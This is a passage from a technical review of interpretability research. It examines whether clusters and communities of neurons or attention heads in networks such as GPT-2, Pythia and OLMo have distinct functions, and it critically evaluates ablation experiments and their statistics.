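In the 2021 version of the study, each half had 100 neurons, which allows 10,000 connections in each direction. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation as the difference between a half's score on its own digit and its score on the other digit, divided by the sum of the two scores. If the scores were 0.9 and 0.3, specialisation would be 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. One of their three measures used trained masks instead of ablation, and the score was the share of surviving weights in each half.

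| Connections each way | Share of all connections inside the halves | Q | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 85 percent | 0.35 | Little or none |
| 1,100 | 90 percent | 0.40 | Starts to rise substantially on the mask measure only |
| 100 | 99 percent | 0.49 | Starts to rise on the other two measures |
| 1 | 99.99 percent | 0.4999 | High on all three |

Even 100 connections were far more than the halves needed to exchange one bit, and nothing in the training discouraged them from exchanging more.

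In the 2025 version, Béna and Goodman used halves of only 25 neurons and found that specialisation also depends on the structure of the task. The halves didn't specialise when the two digits were often the same, because recognising one digit already gives a lot of information about the other. Specialisation was stronger when the halves received letters from two different sets, because learning to recognise one set helps less with the other.

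Specialisation also depended on how limited the network's resources were. When both halves received both digits, the number of neurons mattered most, and the halves specialised only when each was too small to recognise both digits by itself. When each half received only its own digit, the number of connections between the halves mattered most. This suggests that a large network with spare capacity is less likely to specialise, although the experiments varied the size of toy networks and did not test language models.

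The measures also did not detect some specialisation. In one design, each half produced its own answer, and the network used the more confident one. Often one half learned to recognise both digits and made the decisions, while the other only supplied context. This scored as weak specialisation because the measures were based on each half handling one digit, but Béna and Goodman acknowledge that it is arguably a division of labour too. A researcher who tests clusters against a list of expected functions could similarly miss a real module.

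Specialisation can also change while a network is running. When the halves had many connections, specialisation dropped as soon as they started to communicate. When the images were noisy, specialisation kept falling, because each new view of a digit gave the halves new information to exchange. If only one digit had appeared so far, both halves specialised in it. So whether a group of neurons counts as a module can depend on when you measure it.

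In these toy networks, specialisation rose on all three measures only when about 99 percent of connections stayed inside the halves. No trained network described so far is close to that level of separation. Only about 30 percent of link weight stayed inside the clusters in the pruned dropout perceptrons that Filan and colleagues clustered, and roughly 50 percent did in Wang's graph of GPT-2.

This comparison is only suggestive. The other networks have more groups, which makes it harder to keep links within a group, and their links vary in strength. More importantly, Béna and Goodman chose the halves before training, whereas a trained network's clusters may exist because their members work together.

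### Training networks to have clusters

If clusters don't form reliably by themselves, researchers can try to create them during training. Filan and colleagues tried two ways of doing this without changing the network's architecture.

One method encourages clustering by adding a penalty to the training objective, based on the eigenvalues of the matrix used in spectral clustering. The lower the fourth eigenvalue, for example, the more easily the graph divides into four groups. In small perceptrons trained with pruning, penalising the second, third and fourth eigenvalues raised the number of networks that divided into clusters more cleanly than all their shuffled versions from four of ten to seven of ten, but accuracy on new images fell from 93.4 to 89.6 percent.

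The penalty also improved the scores of unpruned networks, but only one in ten scored better than all its shuffles, and the shuffles scored better on average than the networks. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from a change in the distribution of weights rather than from their arrangement.

The other method changes only the starting weights, before normal training. It gives each neuron in the hidden layers one of ten random tags, multiplies the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6, and multiplies those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. All the perceptrons trained this way clustered better than all their shuffled versions, with no loss of accuracy. In pruned networks trained on digits, the share of link weight leaving the clusters fell from 74 to 48 percent. The method worked much worse on convolutional networks. It helped the small ones only before pruning,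 and none of the VGG networks clustered better than all their shuffled versions.

The starting weights show that a cluster's existence may reveal little about its function. The tags were random, so the initial clusters had nothing to do with the task. Training might have given them separate functions, but Filan and colleagues did not test this. Béna and Goodman's results suggest that moderate separation between clusters would not be enough to produce them.

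Training can also encourage separate functions directly. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* trained recurrent networks with two groups of neurons chosen in advance. The training discouraged each group's activity from carrying information about the other's. On a task that required remembering two independent items, the groups specialised. Without this pressure, the neurons responded to a mixture of the two items, even though the task kept the items separate.

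In these networks, the groups separated in function before they separated in structure. Clustering the weights early in training could therefore have missed a functional division that already existed.

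## Do groups of attention heads found from the weights perform a function?

In the image classifiers that Hod and colleagues tested, removing a cluster often did no more damage than removing a random group. Wang reports a much clearer result for the language model GPT-2 small, where removing one community of 30 attention heads destroys nearly all of the model's ability to copy repeated text, while removing 30 random heads hardly affects it. How far this supports community detection depends on which of the 30 heads are responsible for the copying and whether a simpler method would have found them.

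### From scores to communities

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other. Each pair has three composition scores (for queries, keys and copying), which makes 28,512 candidate links. Wang sorts these into 33 sets, one for each type of score and each distance between layers, and converts every score C into

*z = (C − median of its set) / (1.4826 × median distance from that median)*

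The factor 1.4826 puts z on the scale of standard deviations if the scores follow a bell curve. The mean and standard deviation would work badly here because the strong links distort them. When Wang tried them, the estimated spread was up to five times as large and 61 percent of the links disappeared.

Wang next controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected links that are ordinary pairs with a high score by chance. For each type of score, he converts every z into a p-value, the probability that an ordinary pair would score at least that high. He then keeps the k smallest p-values, where k is the largest number for which the kth smallest is at most k × 0.05 / 9,504. If 350 links pass, for example, the cutoff is about 0.0018, or a z of 2.9. About 17 of 9,504 ordinary pairs would score that high by chance, which is 5 percent of 350.

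This procedure selects 1,051 links. The 5 percent figure holds only if the bell curve is accurate far out in its tail, where the selected links are. The procedure also uses the typical trained pair as its baseline, so a selected link is unusually strong for its type and distance. A pair without a link may still communicate.

The Louvain algorithm divides the resulting graph into communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads. Their modularity is no higher than that of a random graph, but ten runs of the algorithm produce mostly the same communities, with an average adjusted Rand index of 0.84.

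The community of 30 heads contains all five that Wang had identified as induction heads from their behaviour. It also contains L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4), which attends to the previous token. Of all the earlier heads, L4H11 has the strongest key score with each of the five induction heads, which fits the known induction mechanism.

A second known circuit matches the communities less closely. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", and three "name-mover" heads do much of the copying of the name to the output. Two of them are in the induction community in all ten runs, and the third never is. If the 25 heads in that community that aren't induction heads had been chosen at random, they would have included at least two of the three name movers about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence that the communities follow circuits in general.

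### Removing the induction community

To remove a head, Wang replaces the information it gathers with its average over a set of reference texts. The head still adds to the residual stream, but it adds the same constant whatever the input. Setting the output to zero would also remove this constant, which later layers have adapted to, and could make the head look more important than it is.

The test measures the induction gain on 32 prompts of repeated random tokens. In the intact model, the average loss is 12.61 on the original tokens and 0.21 on the copy, a gain of 12.40. A loss of 0.21 corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 81 percent. Without the 30 heads, the loss on the copy rises to 11.76, a probability below 0.001 percent. The loss on the original tokens barely changes, at 12.41, so the gain shrinks because copying fails.

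Removing the community therefore destroys 94.7 percent of the gain. For comparison, Wang removed five random sets of 30 heads with the same number in each layer, which destroyed a median of 1.9 percent of the gain and at most 4.9 percent. With only five random sets, a group no better than random would still have the largest effect one time in six, but the gap is far too large for this to be a serious worry.

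A more serious problem is that much of the gap was guaranteed in advance. Any group that contains the five induction heads should do a lot of damage to induction, whatever the other 25 members are. Wang therefore also removed parts of the community, each with its own five random sets:

| Heads removed | Number | Copying destroyed | Random sets, median | Random sets, highest | Added loss on ordinary text |
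|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.09 |
| L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.03 |
| The remaining 24 | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% | 0.21 |
| L4H11 and the remaining 24 | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 0.31 |
| The whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 0.51 |

The fourth row is the best evidence that the community performs a function. Those 25 heads include none of the five known induction heads, yet removing them reduces copying more than removing those five does, and over 20 times as much as removing the most damaging of their random sets. The links in the graph therefore identified other heads that induction depends on.

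The last column shows that the community also does other things. Removing the remaining 24 heads hurts predictions on ordinary text more than twice as much as removing the five induction heads, but hurts copying far less. Wang gives no ordinary-text figures for the random sets, so we can't tell whether 0.51 is more than the effect of removing 30 random heads.

### Are the other 25 heads spares?

Wang concludes that the other members of the community carry redundant machinery that researchers miss when they identify heads one at a time. The numbers only partly support this. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways components can combine, which helps explain why. In an AND gate, a later component needs all its inputs, so removing one does as much damage as removing them all. In an OR gate, any one input is enough, so damage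 appears only when all are removed. In an ADDER gate, the inputs' separate effects add up.

Removing the five induction heads destroys 60.8 percent of copying, and removing the other 25 destroys 72.9 percent. The sum, 133.7 percent, is well above the 94.7 percent destroyed by removing all 30. This overlap suggests that the two groups act like an AND gate, as the induction mechanism predicts, because copying requires both the induction heads and the information they receive about which token came before. If the groups were backups for each other, as in an OR gate, removing either one alone would do little damage, and the sum would be lower than the joint effect.

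The evidence for redundancy comes from removing heads within the group of 25. Removing L4H11 alone destroys 1.9 percent and removing the other 24 destroys 13.5 percent, but removing all 25 destroys 72.9 percent. More than 50 points of that damage appear only when both L4H11 and the other 24 are gone, as in an OR gate. Most likely, some of the 24 can perform L4H11's function when it is missing.

Studies of other models make this plausible. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers on a task that requires induction. They found three previous-token heads in the first layer, each of which was enough for at least one of the strongest induction heads to perform above chance. The induction heads could also replace one another. Accuracy was about 98 percent both when the strongest induction head was the only active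 head in the second layer and when it was the only one removed.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a similar difference in a model the size of GPT-2 small. The intact model copied correctly 16.1 percent of the time. Removing any one of three induction heads lowered that by 5 to 10 percentage points, but removing any one of three previous-token heads lowered it by at most 1 point. This could mean that other previous-token heads compensate when one is removed, or that these three didn't matter.

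Wang removed L4H11 only by itself, so his results don't show which of the other 24 heads replaces it. Removing L4H11 together with each of the 24 in turn would take 24 short experiments and might identify the replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of search to find the backups for the three name-mover heads. Removing those three heads along with eight known backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of all 11 heads' individual effects.

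Some copying also survives without the five induction heads. 39 percent of the gain remains, and almost all of that disappears when the other 25 heads are removed too. The 25 may include more induction heads, since Wang took only the five with the highest scores on a behavioural test, and the sixth may do much the same thing. Alternatively, induction heads outside the community may depend on the previous-token heads inside it. In that case the community would be necessary for copying without containing all the heads that carry it out. Keeping the 30 heads and removing the other 114 would help to decide between these explanations.

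These comparisons all measure copying by loss, which is logarithmic. On another scale, such as the share of tokens that the model copies correctly, the effects of the same removals might look more additive or less so. Olsson and colleagues also warn that in-context learning isn't a sum of the contributions of individual heads, so no single percentage can measure how much a head contributes.

### The same test in larger models

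Wang repeated the experiment in five more models. For each one, he built a new graph and removed the community with the most induction heads. For comparison, he removed two kinds of random set, one with the same number of heads in each layer as the community, and one with the same total number of heads, all from outside the community. The table shows the percentage of copying destroyed. He drew new random sets for GPT-2 small, so their figures differ slightly from those above.

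| Model | Heads in community | Top five induction heads inside | Five heads alone | Community without them | Whole community | Random, matched by layer | Random, matched by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 5 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 5 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 4 | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
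| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 5 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 3 | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 4 | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

GPT-2 medium is the clearest replication but also the strangest, because removing its top five induction heads barely affects copying, while removing the other 42 heads in the community reduces it by three quarters. Wang attributes this to compensation by other heads. Another possible explanation is that larger models have more induction heads, so the top five leave some out.

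In GPT-2 large, the community is a quarter of the model. Removing it raises the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 and makes even the original random tokens harder to predict, so part of the effect is general damage. Removing random sets of this size also destroys at least a fifth of copying. A figure above 100 percent means that the model predicts the copy worse than the original.

The GPT-Neo result does not support the claim that the community performs a function, because ablating random sets of heads does nearly as much damage as ablating the community. Wang also treats this result as a caveat rather than evidence. He suggests that the model is fragile because 43 percent of the variation in its residual stream lies along a single dimension.

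Pythia-160m copies poorly before any heads are removed, with a loss of 7.33 on repeated tokens. Its community contains only three of the top five induction heads, and removing the whole community harms copying less than removing all of it except those three.

In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 43 percent of all heads, and more than half the heads in 17 layers. Those layers don't have enough other heads to match it, so half of each layer-matched "random" set comes from the community. Removing these sets destroys 90.5 percent of copying, so removing about half of the community does nearly as much damage as removing all of it. The size-matched sets are a more informative comparison because they contain only heads from outside the community. Removing 443 of those 581 heads destroys only 2.9 percent of copying. The graph has therefore separated heads needed for copying from heads that aren't,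 but a group of 443 heads is too large to show much about how the model copies.

The result is therefore convincing in GPT-2 small and medium, which belong to the same family, and partly convincing in the two Pythia models. There is no result for Pythia-6.9B because the assembled model needed more memory than Wang's machine had.

None of these experiments tests whether a model trained again from different starting weights would have a similar community. The ten runs for GPT-2 small varied only the Louvain search, and the ablation used only the first run's partition. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* applied its method to six small models that differed only in their random seed, and it picked out a different set of heads in each for the same retrieval task. In one of them, removing four heads from the first layer cut accuracy from 84 to 15 percent, while removing the four heads picked out in another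 had almost no effect. A list of the heads in a community may therefore apply to only one training run of a model.

### Would a simpler method find the same heads?

Without community detection, a researcher could start with the five known induction heads and add the 25 heads most strongly linked to them. L4H11 would be among the first added, and its spares would probably be included too, because they would have to supply the same information to the same keys. If removing this group also destroyed 95 percent of copying, the composition scores would be enough to explain the result, and the communities would add nothing. Wang doesn't make this comparison. His random sets match the community in size and layers but not in how strongly their members link to the induction heads, so they can't show whether the community matters beyond those links.

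He does rank neurons this way, summing each GPT-2 small neuron's squared composition scores with the five induction heads. Removing the top 1,000 neurons (2.7 percent of the total) destroys 19.5 percent of copying, compared with a median of 0.1 percent for matched random sets. Removing the top 100 destroys only 0.6 percent. So a direct ranking finds neurons that matter without partitioning the graph. Ranking heads the same way would be an obvious alternative to the community.

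Unlike a ranking, though, community detection doesn't need a starting point, so its advantage would show in communities whose function nobody knew beforehand. But Wang removed only the induction community, whose function he knew, and none of the other four, which contain 103 heads in total. In his limitations section, he acknowledges that the evidence rests on one capability and says that the role of the other communities "lies outside this paper's scope".

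One success can't show how often communities have a function, especially when it is the case most likely to succeed. As with Hod and colleagues' clusters, a few of GPT-2's communities might matter a lot and the rest no more than random groups. A first step would be to remove each of the five communities in turn and measure several abilities, including copying and completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. If each removal harmed a different ability, that would suggest the communities have different functions. If removing each of the other four only raised the loss on all text by similar amounts, the induction community would be an exception.

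Wang also notes that he tested mainly heads, not neurons, and only in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. He adds that heads and neurons may be the wrong units, and suggests building the same kind of graph from learned features, which are directions that a separate network extracts from a model's activity.

### A different score gives different links

The communities also depend on how one measures the match between two heads. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that the composition score gives too much weight to a few dominant directions. Their alternative ignores how strongly a head uses each direction. A head in GPT-2 small can write in 64 directions and read in 64, and the Projection Kernel measures how much two such sets overlap:

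*PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₆₄*

Here θ₁ is the smallest angle between any direction in one set and any direction in the other, θ₂ is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The result is 64 if the sets are identical and averages 64²/768 = 5.3 if they are random. If one head writes evenly to 64 directions and another reads evenly from the same 64, the pair has the highest possible PK but a composition score of 0.125. Wang objects that PK discards information about how strong a channel is, but both measures are reasonable ways to define a match.

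Yamagiwa and colleagues compared PK with the composition score on 36 heads in GPT-2 small with known roles, mostly in the name-copying task. They ranked all 9,504 pairs by each score and measured how early the known heads appeared, on a scale where 1 is perfect and a random order would give about 0.25. Averaged over the three types of link, PK scored 0.395 and the composition score 0.265, barely better than random. The composition score did best on links into keys, at 0.352. Induction depends on those links, so induction may be an unusually favourable test for Wang's graph. But the comparison counts every head without a known role as a mistake, and Yamagiwa and colleagues accept that the composition score may detect relationships that their labels leave out.

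The two scores agree well over all pairs (rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89) but not among pairs in the top 3 percent on either score (−0.25 to 0.19). Wang's graph keeps only the top 3.7 percent of links, which is close to the range where the scores disagree, so a graph built from PK could have quite different communities. Yamagiwa and colleagues draw only the 20 strongest links of each type and neither look for communities nor remove groups of heads, so it is unknown whether the induction community would still appear with a different score.

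The strength of the links between heads is not a reliable guide to function. The head L4H7 has strong links to many others, which suggests that it is a centre of communication, but it attends almost entirely to its own position and so moves very little information between tokens. Some known links in the name-copying circuit are too weak to rank among the top 30 of their type.

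## Do attention heads that are active together form a working unit?

Researchers can also group heads by when they are active, rather than by their weights. Xu did this in three language models and then removed one group in each of five experiments. In four experiments, this did more damage than removing random heads, but in the fifth it lowered the model's loss.

Two of the models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, are dense, so every token passes through the same components. The third, OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through 8 of the 64 MLPs in each layer. Pythia has 128 heads, and the other two have 256 each.

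### From attention weights to groups

Xu ran each model on 2,000 passages of 256 tokens and looked at every head at one position per passage. The procedure goes like this:

1. Record the largest attention weight that the head gives to any token. A high value means that the head is focused on one token, whichever token that is.
2. Compare this value with the head's own median over all the passages. The head counts as "on" (+1) above its median and "off" (−1) otherwise, so every head is on for half the passages.
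3. Fit an Ising model, which gives each pair of heads a coupling.
4. Group the heads by spectral clustering, with the absolute sizes of the couplings as link weights.
5. Choose one group, set the output of its heads to zero, and compare the damage with that from five random sets of the same size.

The Ising model comes from physics, where it describes a magnet as many atoms that each point up or down and influence one another. Here the heads take the place of atoms, and every combination of states has a probability:

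*p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)*

The state of head i is sᵢ, and hᵢ sets how often that head is on overall. Heads i and j tend to be in the same state when their coupling, Jᵢⱼ, is positive, and in opposite states when it is negative.

Unlike correlations, couplings leave out indirect relationships. Suppose heads A and B each have a coupling of 0.5 with head C but none with each other. The states of A and B still have a correlation of 0.21, only because both are coupled to C. To separate direct from indirect relationships, Xu uses logistic regression to predict each head's state from the states of all the others. With a coupling of 0.3, turning one head on multiplies the odds that the other is on by 3.3, if every other head stays the same.

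Xu adapted this method from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), which groups features instead of heads. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns such features and describes a model's activity as a sum of a few of them. In Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, concepts such as the days of the week form curves in the space of activity, and one feature often covers only part of a curve. Features for different parts rarely fire together, so they have strong negative couplings even though they belong to the same concept. The method therefore ignores the sign of a coupling.

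Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of linking features, using nine features they knew represented colours, days or temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one feature fires when another does) separated the three concepts best. Linking features by the similarity of their directions failed. Applied without labels, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected one for imprecision and measurement error in scientific writing. They judged groups by whether the features together reproduced a coherent shape, and didn't remove any features. They call such grouping "a workaround, not a solution", because many features respond to a mixture of things.

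The method may suit heads less well. Without the signs of the couplings, a "co-activation" community can group heads that are never active at the same time. In Xu's tightest group, all ten couplings were positive, but the paper doesn't report the signs for the other groups. The median split also makes every head equally active, which removes one of the problems the Ising model was meant to solve. In the two dense models, a simpler measure of how well one head's state predicts another's matched known head types about twice as well.

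### What the removals did

Xu used natural text and synthetic passages. Each synthetic passage contains a random pair of tokens, some filler, and then the first token of the pair again, so the correct next token is the second token of the pair. The table shows the change in loss, accuracy and the correct token's logit, which is its raw score before the model converts all the scores into probabilities.

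| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Change in loss, random sets (± standard deviation) | Accuracy | Change in correct token's logit | z-scores for loss, accuracy, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, synthetic | 5, in layer 0 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | 1.0% to 0.25% | −1.57 | 1.8, −2.0, −2.7 |
| Pythia, synthetic | 25, in seven layers | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | – | −0.64 | 2.1, −1.2, −2.1 |
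| OLMo, natural | 10, in layers 0 and 1 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | 27.8% to 10.4% | −4.88 | 36.4, −50.6, −50.9 |
| Pythia, natural | 9, in layers 0 to 3 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | 27.9% to 21.1% | −3.00 | 2.0, −9.9, −52.5 |
| OLMoE, natural, passages used to find the group | 22, in eight layers | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | down 1.7 points | −1.52 | −5.6, −0.2, −3.0 |
| OLMoE, natural, other passages | the same 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 ± 0.07 | up 1.2 points | +0.24 | −12.9 for loss |

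Each z-score is the group's effect minus the average effect of the five random sets, divided by the standard deviation of those five effects. The score can be large because the group's effect is large or because the random sets happen to have similar effects. OLMo's z-score for loss is 36 on natural text, 20 times its score on synthetic text, but the loss rose less (by 1.44 nats, compared with 1.85). If the random sets' effects had varied as much as they did on synthetic text, the z-score would have been about 2.3. Xu also warns against reading the 36 as a measure of strength.

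The effect is still substantial. A rise of 1.44 nats means the probability of the correct token typically fell by a factor of about four. Accuracy fell by almost two thirds after only 10 of 256 heads were removed.

The synthetic results are harder to interpret because the models can barely do the task. OLMo gets 20 of 2,000 passages right, and 5 when the group is removed. Its loss before any removal is 9.47, which is worse than the 9.20 it would get by guessing evenly among the 9,900 tokens used for the pairs. Nearly all of the rise in loss must therefore come from passages the model already got wrong.

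OLMo's synthetic group also isn't the induction circuit. *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, an earlier paper by Xu, identified three induction heads in OLMo, in layers 2, 4 and 12. Removing those three lowered accuracy from 1.0 to 0.05 percent. The five heads in the new group are all in layer 0 and attend mainly to the current token. Removing these five raised the loss slightly more than removing all 16 heads in that layer, which Xu takes as a sign that they account for nearly all of the layer's contribution to the task. That may be right, but the increase in loss could also have reached a ceiling.

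Pythia's synthetic group includes 10 of the model's 13 known previous-token heads, which induction depends on. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports that removing eight previous-token heads took Pythia's accuracy on this task from 4.05 percent to zero. So, as with Wang's induction community, removing any group that contained these heads would hurt performance, and the group's other 15 heads may add little. Xu calls this result a weak pass and says the group is too diffuse to count as a circuit.

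### What does a lower logit mean?

Pythia's result on natural text is the strangest of the four passes, because the correct token's logit fell by 3.0 while the loss barely changed. Xu attributes the small change in loss to later layers partly reconstructing what the removed heads contributed, and recommends the correct token's logit as the main measure for such tests.

I don't think the numbers support either point. For a single prediction,

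*loss = log(sum of exp(logit) over all tokens) − logit of the correct token*

Lowering every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. When the heads were removed from Pythia, the correct token's logit fell by 3.00 but the loss rose by only 0.05, so the log-sum-exp of all the logits must have fallen by 2.95. The logits of competing tokens therefore dropped almost as much as the correct token's. Later layers may have compensated for the removal, or the removal may just have lowered all the logits together. Accuracy is better evidence that the group matters, since the model got about 136 fewer passages right without it.

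The loss can also be misleading, because removing random heads lowered it on the natural text in all three models. Pythia gets 28 percent of these passages right but has an average loss of 5.96, so when it is wrong, it must give the correct token a probability of only about one in several thousand. Such a model can lower its loss by spreading probability more evenly across tokens, without getting more answers right.

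### Were the random sets a fair comparison?

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* requires random heads to come from the same layers as the tested heads, because layers differ in how much they affect the output. Both synthetic tests followed this rule. For the natural text, however, the paper describes only random sets of equal size, and its general procedure draws them from any heads outside the group.

This matters a lot for OLMo, whose natural-text group lies entirely in layers 0 and 1. Ten heads drawn at random from the other 246 would include, on average, fewer than one from those layers. Damage to the earliest layers can spread through all the later ones, so damaging the group might do more harm than damaging random heads because of its position.

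Many heads in later layers may also do very little on a given text. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), Xu found that 58 percent of Pythia's heads, 81 percent of OLMo's and 76 percent of OLMoE's end up as first-token heads, which give the first token at least 30 times the attention that an even spread would. None of them are in layers 0 or 1. If the OLMo figure holds on natural text, about eight of the ten heads in a typical random set for OLMo were first-token heads. This would explain why the five random sets had such small and similar effects, and hence the z-score of 36. But these percentages come from the synthetic text, and on natural text Xu labels some heads in OLMo's group as first-token heads too.

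The two tests with random heads from the same layers produced z-scores of about 2. Repeating the natural-text test for OLMo this way would be easy, because the other heads in layers 0 and 1 can form more than 100,000 different sets with the right number in each layer.

However, drawing random sets from the same layers can leave too few heads to choose from. If the random sets exclude the group's own heads, as the general procedure requires, Pythia's synthetic test draws 25 heads from only 31. Any two of those sets share at least 19 heads, so five sets are far from five independent comparisons. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* also shows that the effects of removing random heads can vary widely in Pythia. Removing each of nine random sets, all matched by layer to the same group of heads, gave accuracies from 0.65 to 36 percent on the synthetic task, compared with 4.05 percent for the intact model.

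### The group whose removal helped

On natural text, the clusters initially found in OLMoE barely matched the known head types. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) was 0.006, compared with 0.20 for OLMo and 0.35 for Pythia. Xu suspected that heads might work together differently depending on which experts a passage activates, and that pooling the passages hid this pattern.

Xu therefore sorted the passages into four sets by their routing and clustered the heads separately in each. In one set of 637 passages, the ARI rose to 0.191. To check whether this was only the effect of picking the best of four results, Xu split the passages at random ten times. The best ARI from each random split averaged 0.085 and never exceeded 0.151, so 0.191 is 3.05 standard deviations above that average. Xu then removed the most isolated group of heads found in that set, and the loss fell.

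This case matters most because it is the only one in which the statistical check and the removal test gave conflicting results. If all five groups had passed, one could argue that a careful statistical check makes removal unnecessary. Here, Xu had a plausible reason for the missing pattern, recovered it, and compared it with a sensible baseline. A researcher who stopped there could have reported a module that operates only under certain routing. If that module were real, removing it should have made predictions worse, mainly on the passages where Xu found it. Instead, removal lowered the loss on those passages, and lowered it almost twice as much on the others.

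The disagreement is less direct than it looks. The 3.05 measures how well the whole partition matched the known head types, and only 2 of the 22 removed heads had a known type. It is therefore strong evidence that the partition contained some structure, but weak evidence about this group. Xu didn't remove any other group from OLMoE, or any group found on the synthetic text, where OLMoE's clusters matched the known types about as well as the dense models' clusters did.

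A lower loss after removal doesn't prove that the group has no function. Accuracy hardly changed, so the removal may mostly have made wrong answers less confident. Removing heads that sharpen the model's predictions would have that effect, and sharpening is a function, even if it was unhelpful on these passages. Xu instead describes the group's contribution as noise that varies with routing. *Causal Head Gating* classifies heads as facilitating, interfering or irrelevant for a given task. By that standard, the OLMoE group interferes on this text, since removing it had a much larger effect than removing random heads.

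How "on" was defined may have contributed to the failure. If a head attends mostly to the first token when idle, a very high maximum weight probably means that it is idle, and two such heads would count as active together whenever both were idle. On the synthetic text, Xu found no first-token heads in the layers that contain OLMo's two groups and Pythia's natural-text group, while the OLMoE group extends to layer 15. This would fit the pattern of passes and failures if it also held on natural text, but on natural text some heads in OLMo's group do count as first-token heads. A simpler explanation for the pattern is that early layers matter more.

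### How much did known head types guide the search?

Xu presents the clustering as unsupervised, and the couplings do use no labels. But Xu chose the number of clusters, from 4 to 12, by which partition best matched the known head types. The choice of group to remove also used them:

*score = purity × isolation × size factor*

Purity is the share of the group's labelled heads that belong to the most common type. Isolation is the average coupling strength inside the group divided by its average coupling strength with the other heads. The size factor favours larger groups up to a limit. A researcher without labels could not have followed this procedure and might have chosen a different group.

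Xu also tested only one group per clustering, 5 of 40, and each was meant to be the most promising available. The four passes therefore show that clustering can find heads that matter, but not how often it does. Xu also based the size limits on the results, setting them around OLMo's five-head group, the tightest in the study. Pythia's 25-head group exceeds the stated maximum of 12.

The groups also change with the text. For the same model, the ARI between the partitions from synthetic and natural text was between 0 and 0.15. OLMo's two groups, for example, share only two heads. According to an article in Transformer Circuits Thread about a tool for visualizing heads, earlier work had shown that a head's behaviour can look quite different on broad data than on a specific dataset. A co-activation group is therefore at best a unit for one kind of text, unless someone shows that it reappears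 on others.

### When pattern and function come apart

Xu also tested two other easily computed signs that a head has a function. Selectivity is the attention that a head pays to the usual target of its type, relative to a baseline, and a value of 30 is enough to label the head. The participation ratio is roughly the number of independent directions that a head's output covers across different inputs. Xu took heads whose type was known at the end of training and removed them from copies of the model saved earlier in training.

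The two signs gave both false negatives and false positives. After 2 billion tokens of training, the OLMo heads that would later attend to the first token had a selectivity of only 0.6, but removing them lowered accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than removing random sets of heads did. Results were similar for Pythia after 2 billion tokens and OLMoE after 20 billion. Pythia's previous-token heads already had a selectivity of 74 and a participation ratio of 32 after 1 billion tokens, but removing them lowered the loss and did not reduce accuracy.

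Xu concludes that attention pattern and function are different things, rather than a weak and a strong measure of the same thing. I agree, but the future first-token heads may have had a different function when Xu removed them early in training. Xu labelled them by what they became, and heads can change roles. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu reports that OLMoE's two most selective early induction heads fell from selectivities of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1 by the end of training. In each of the three models, only about a third of the heads that were in either the first group of induction heads to form or the final group were in both.

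The previous-token heads may have formed before any later head could use their output, which would explain why removing them had no effect. Xu leaves this possibility open. Induction heads are the other half of the circuit, and Pythia's strongest one had a selectivity of only 3.9 after about 1 billion tokens but reached 172 by 6 billion.

The size of these effects is hard to judge because the paper gives only z-scores for the earlier checkpoints. It also doesn't report how many heads each test removed. OLMo's final first-token class contains four fifths of the model's heads, so removing all of them would have left too few others to form a random set of equal size.

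### What Xu does not claim, and later work

Xu's own list of what the study does not claim is unusually long:

- It says nothing about clustering the features of sparse autoencoders, which Bhalla and colleagues validated in a different way.
- It doesn't show that co-activation clustering works for dense models in general. Larger models, other architectures, code, mathematics and languages other than English remain untested.
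- It doesn't show that mixture-of-experts models resist interpretation. Other such models, other ways of sorting passages by routing, or other methods might succeed.
- It gives no full account of how the groups develop during training.
- It doesn't show that the Ising model is the right way to link heads.

Xu adds that setting a head's output to zero is a harsh intervention. If OLMoE is unusually sensitive to zeroing, replacing the output with an average instead could reverse the difference between the dense models and OLMoE.

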